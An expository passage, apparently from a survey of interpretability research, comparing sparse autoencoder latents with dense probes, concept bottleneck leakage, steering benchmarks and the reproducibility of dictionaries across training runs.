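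De Santis and colleagues' own model, M-CBM, takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the network's activations. GPT-4.1 names each concept and labels about a thousand images for it, without restricting it to particular classes. With five contributing concepts, M-CBM scored 73.70 percent on CUB, compared with 76.67 percent for the original network. Its real concepts beat random words when three to five concepts contributed, but did about equally well when ten or more did. Even at low counts, random words did far better than chance, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the number of contributing concepts doesn't eliminate leakage.

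A sparse code can also carry information that its labels don't name. Specifying which 20 of 15,000 concepts are active takes about 216 bits, while naming one of a thousand classes takes about 10, so a code like SpLiCE's has ample room for extra information. Whether it carries any depends on how the code is made, and SpLiCE at least doesn't use the classes to make it.

### Hidden information in a dozen scores

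Recovering an activation from its concept scores takes hundreds of them, but leakage doesn't. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, studied it with pictures of fictional robots that belong to one of two types, depending on the shapes of their body parts. They wrote the rule themselves, so they knew every robot's true concepts. The table shows a model's accuracy before and after they corrected its uncertain concepts with the true answers:

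| Where the concepts came from | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 7 | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Parts that annotators would list | 12 | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same parts, labelled by CLIP | 12 | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 12 | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 12 | 74.2% | 68.4% |

In the first two rows, correct concepts improve the model's decisions, as they should in a bottleneck model. In the other three, which use the label-free method, correct concepts make the decisions worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own concept scores, so that 0.7 became 1 and 0.3 became 0. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, which shows that the model had been relying on the exact values of the scores.

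Rounding can also do harm without any leakage, because it discards genuine uncertainty and gives the head more extreme values than it was trained on. However, the models in the first two rows gained more from the true answers than from their own rounded ones, so corrected values can help when the concepts fit the task. Leakage is also easy in this task, because a single bit separates two types of robot. Skirzyński and colleagues report the same drop on two real datasets.

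Unlike the measures of Parisini and colleagues, the rounding test needs no true concept labels. Researchers could run it on EZPC, but they would first have to choose a cosine threshold above which a concept counts as present.

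## How sparse dictionaries compare with dense baselines in use

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders mostly on language models, where the natural baseline is a dense method that uses the same activations without a dictionary. The simplest is a linear probe, a logistic regression trained to distinguish activations from texts with and without a concept. It produces a dense score for that one concept, using a direction learned from labelled examples.

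### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder's reconstruction v̂ = Dz + b, where b is a constant, differs from v by an error e = v − v̂. A common way to measure the effect of this error is to run the language model with v̂ in place of v and see how much worse it predicts the next token.

An average over all tokens can hide the loss of one concept, and a small error can matter a great deal. For example, if v = (10, 1) and the dictionary reconstructs it as (10, 0), the reconstruction captures 99 percent of the activation's squared length, but a later layer that uses only the second entry receives 0 instead of 1.

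In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained linear probes on activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognise prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They then trained the same kind of probe on a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of those activations. Using the reconstructions lowered AUROC by only 0.0018 on test prompts similar to the training data, but by 0.048 on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply). A drop of 0.048 means that the probe scored the harmless prompt higher in about 48 more of every 1,000 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced this drop only to 0.039.

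Interventions can avoid this damage by adding the error back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set one latent f to a chosen strength α, reconstruct the activation and then add e. Everything else cancels, so the new activation is

v + (α − z_f)d_f

The model receives its original activation plus a vector along one dictionary direction. This tests that direction, but it can't show whether the rest of the dictionary is complete, because the error term restores whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

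Tracing an output back to latents requires accounting for the error in the same way. If a later quantity is g · v for some vector g, the error contributes g · e to it. An attribution graph, which traces an output back through latents in several layers, needs an entry for g · e wherever latents replace activations. Like the remainder ρ in SCOPE's formula, this unnamed entry makes the sum exact however much the dictionary misses. It is therefore more relevant to measure the error's share of g · v than the size of e. In the example above, the error makes up 1 percent of the activation's squared length but accounts for everything the later layer reads.

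### Detecting a concept with a few latents

The largest comparison of probes is by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They expected latents to help most in difficult conditions, because a probe that starts from meaningful concepts should need less data to find the right concept.

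For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers, then fitted a logistic regression to them as the sparse probe. There were five dense methods, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network. To keep the comparison fair, they imitated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and asked whether the practitioner's test results improved when sparse probes were added to the options.

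With plenty of balanced data, a practitioner choosing between sparse and dense probes would have picked a sparse one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Sparse probes also gave no meaningful advantage when training data were scarce or unbalanced. With wrong labels, validation data couldn't guide the choice, so the sparse probe was compared directly with logistic regression, and it again showed no advantage.

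The results were often worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent seemed to detect mentions of living rooms, with an AUC of 0.99 on English text, the only text on which that label had been checked. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, because it was active on the English phrase but not on the French one.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse probes with access to every token in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 of their datasets by taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. The sparse probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent, but the dense probes in that comparison still used only the last token. When they added a dense probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and allowed either the last-token or the multi-token version of each type of probe, the win rate fell to 8.7 percent.

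The researchers found, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did, that less sparse autoencoders, which have more active latents, made better probes. They also compared eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that the newer ones were not significantly better. In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

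Smith and colleagues at DeepMind got similar results on harmful prompts. A dense linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 even on unfamiliar prompts. No single sparse autoencoder latent could fit the training set. About twenty together could, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team had expected the dense probe to do worse on unfamiliar prompts, because it has more room to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

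In the discussion of the post, the interpretability researcher Marks objected to this reading because a sparse probe can generalise badly even if the dictionary describes the model perfectly. The experiment tests a claim about classification, namely that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. "Harmful intent" may also not be a single concept inside Gemma, in which case a dense probe can combine dozens of clues, which a short list of latents can't do. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that one this large suggests the dictionary lacks the right concepts.

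Marks's objection holds for the sparse probes but not for the test on reconstructions. The probe in that test could use all of v̂, not just a few latents, so its losses on unfamiliar prompts suggest that the dictionary had dropped information.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a direction can both detect a concept and change what a model writes. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model wrote 144 training texts per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

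For steering, they pushed the activations along each method's direction while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a failure on any one of them brings it to zero. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
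|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent, chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

"Difference in means" subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction to both detect and steer the concept. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights.

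The concepts came from the published names of the autoencoders' own latents. A language model had written those names, and many were poor, so the autoencoders had less of an advantage than this choice might suggest. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose each latent, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the dense methods. Most of the detection gap therefore came from not knowing which latent to use. Steering didn't improve, so the latent that best detects a concept is evidently not always the one that best produces it.

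The row for word counts matters most for faithfulness. That classifier uses only the counts of words in the text, with no access to Gemma's internals, and still detects concepts with an AUROC of 0.914. A probe's AUROC of 0.940 is therefore very little evidence of what Gemma does with the concept.

The linear probe and the difference in means detect concepts equally well, but the difference in means steers more than twice as well. To see how this can happen, suppose a concept adds a = (1, 0) to the activation, and an unrelated signal adds a varying amount of b = (1, 1). The best detector is w = (1, −1), because its dot product with a is 1 and with b is 0. But w equals 2a − b, so steering with it adds the concept and also pushes the unrelated signal below its normal level. The difference in means returns a itself, provided the unrelated signal is equally common in texts with and without the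 concept. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2014 paper by Haufe and co-workers on this distinction, and for the same reason they steer with the dictionary's directions rather than the encoder's.

A dense probe can detect a concept better than sparse latents do and still be a worse guide to what affects the model. Sparse latents scored 0.165 on steering, against 0.098 for the probe. Both scores are very low on a scale that goes up to 2, and the difference in means, which is as dense as the probe, beat them both. Successful steering shows that later layers react to a strong push along a direction, but it doesn't prove that the model uses that direction in ordinary text. Showing that requires removing the direction and seeing what changes.

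### A better result for steering in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen think *AxBench* made sparse autoencoders look worse than they are. They matched latents to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, instead of relying on names written by a language model. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity across a post predicts the tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs.

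On Gemma-2-9B, the pairs from several forums steered about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but prompting remained better. A random sample of 100 latents with their original names scored about as low as Wu and colleagues had reported, so the improvement came from the choice of latents and names. Leaving out the check on a latent's effect made only a modest difference, so latents that matched a tag well also tended to produce the topic, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen.

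The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' concepts, which are more complex and less familiar than tags such as "baseball". Prompting scored higher on the tags than on those concepts, and LoRA might have done the same. Because the experiment kept only the 50 best pairs, it measures how well the best latents steer, but not how often a dictionary has a usable latent for a concept that someone needs. *AxBench* underrated the good latents in sparse autoencoders, but its ranking of prompting above sparse autoencoders still holds.

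The main experiment used very sparse autoencoders, with about 10 active latents per token, but denser ones steered about equally well. If high sparsity made directions more faithful to the model, one would expect the sparser autoencoders to steer better.

### Whether a second training run finds the same latents

If a dictionary contains the concepts that a model uses, training it again should recover them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They paired the latents of the two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners, once using the encoder directions and once using the dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity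 of at least 0.7 in each.

By this standard, 42 percent of 32,768 latents were shared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 percent of about 131,000 were shared for Llama 3 8B. With nine training runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of one run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, so a clear meaning doesn't show that a latent belongs to a unique list of the model's concepts.

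An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its results were robust to the choice of random seed. Paulo and Belrose suggest that its smaller dictionaries and different training method may explain why. In their own tests, dictionaries trained with different seeds agreed less when they were larger and more when they were trained for longer. An ordinary sparsity penalty also gave more stable results than TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. Codes with fewer active latents were more reproducible, although denser ones made better probes.

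Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 96 autoencoders for GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. This is consistent with the earlier figures because the new test is easier to pass. It compares only the dictionary directions and lets several latents match the same partner, and the dictionaries had only 16,384 entries. Recurrence also varied widely between latents, with many recurring in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

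The unstable latents, those that failed to recur, mattered less. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Switching off the stable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Descriptions of the unstable latents were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of them, compared with 11.3 percent for stable latents.

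Even the unstable latents were not simply noise. Individually they changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

The directions within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 finds no matches. EZPC's rotated axes have the same ambiguity, but this method's sparsity was supposed to remove it.

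So Paulo and Belrose's result holds for the dictionary as a whole, but it is less damaging than it seemed for the latents that contribute most. An explanation that lists only those latents would probably change less from run to run than the full dictionary does, though Gerasimov and colleagues compared groups of latents, not explanations.

They also partly remedied the instability by pooling the dictionaries of several runs and keeping the latents most likely to recur. The resulting autoencoders were more stable and reconstructed activations about as well as before. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead changes the training and reports closer agreement between runs on Gemma 2 2B. It attributes the stability of a rival method to starting all runs from the same initial values. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar worry about the public Gemma Scope collection, whose makers started every autoencoder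 from the same random seed.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct, since both runs can contain the same error. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known concepts, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. For real networks, Rocchi and colleagues suggest a partial check, which is whether a few dictionary entries can be combined to give the concept directions that a bottleneck model learned from human labels. A failure casts doubt on the dictionary, but the check can't detect errors in concepts that the labels don't cover.

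### Finding what nobody thought to label

The clearest advantage of a sparse dictionary is that it doesn't start with labelled examples of a known concept, as all the dense methods in these tests do. The DeepMind team used one to inspect their training data and found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to detect question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They corrected this and other accidental differences before running the comparison, so the dense probe that outperformed the dictionary used data that the dictionary had helped to correct.

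Kantamneni and colleagues also used single latents to find flaws in two datasets. One latent was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset labels as correct. They had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label differed from the dataset's for 25 percent of them. On the mislabeled sentences, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the raw activations, which had been trained on the faulty labels. In the other dataset, a punctuation latent led them to notice that texts by ChatGPT usually ended in a full stop and texts by people often in a space.

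The researchers later found that a dense probe could have revealed the problem in both cases. For the second dataset, they ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. A dictionary still makes the search easier because it splits the evidence into several latents that researchers can inspect separately, while a probe combines all of it in a single direction.

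Marks sees the most promise in a different kind of task, where people know about an unwanted concept but have no data that isolate it. His example is a classifier that infers people's professions from their biographies and has learned to rely on gender. If gender and profession always go together in the training data, a dense probe for one will also pick up the other. With a sparse dictionary, a person can read the names of the latents that the classifier depends on and switch off those that concern gender. He and his colleagues did this successfully in 2024. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive, but he maintains that there will be harder cases with no such words to delete.
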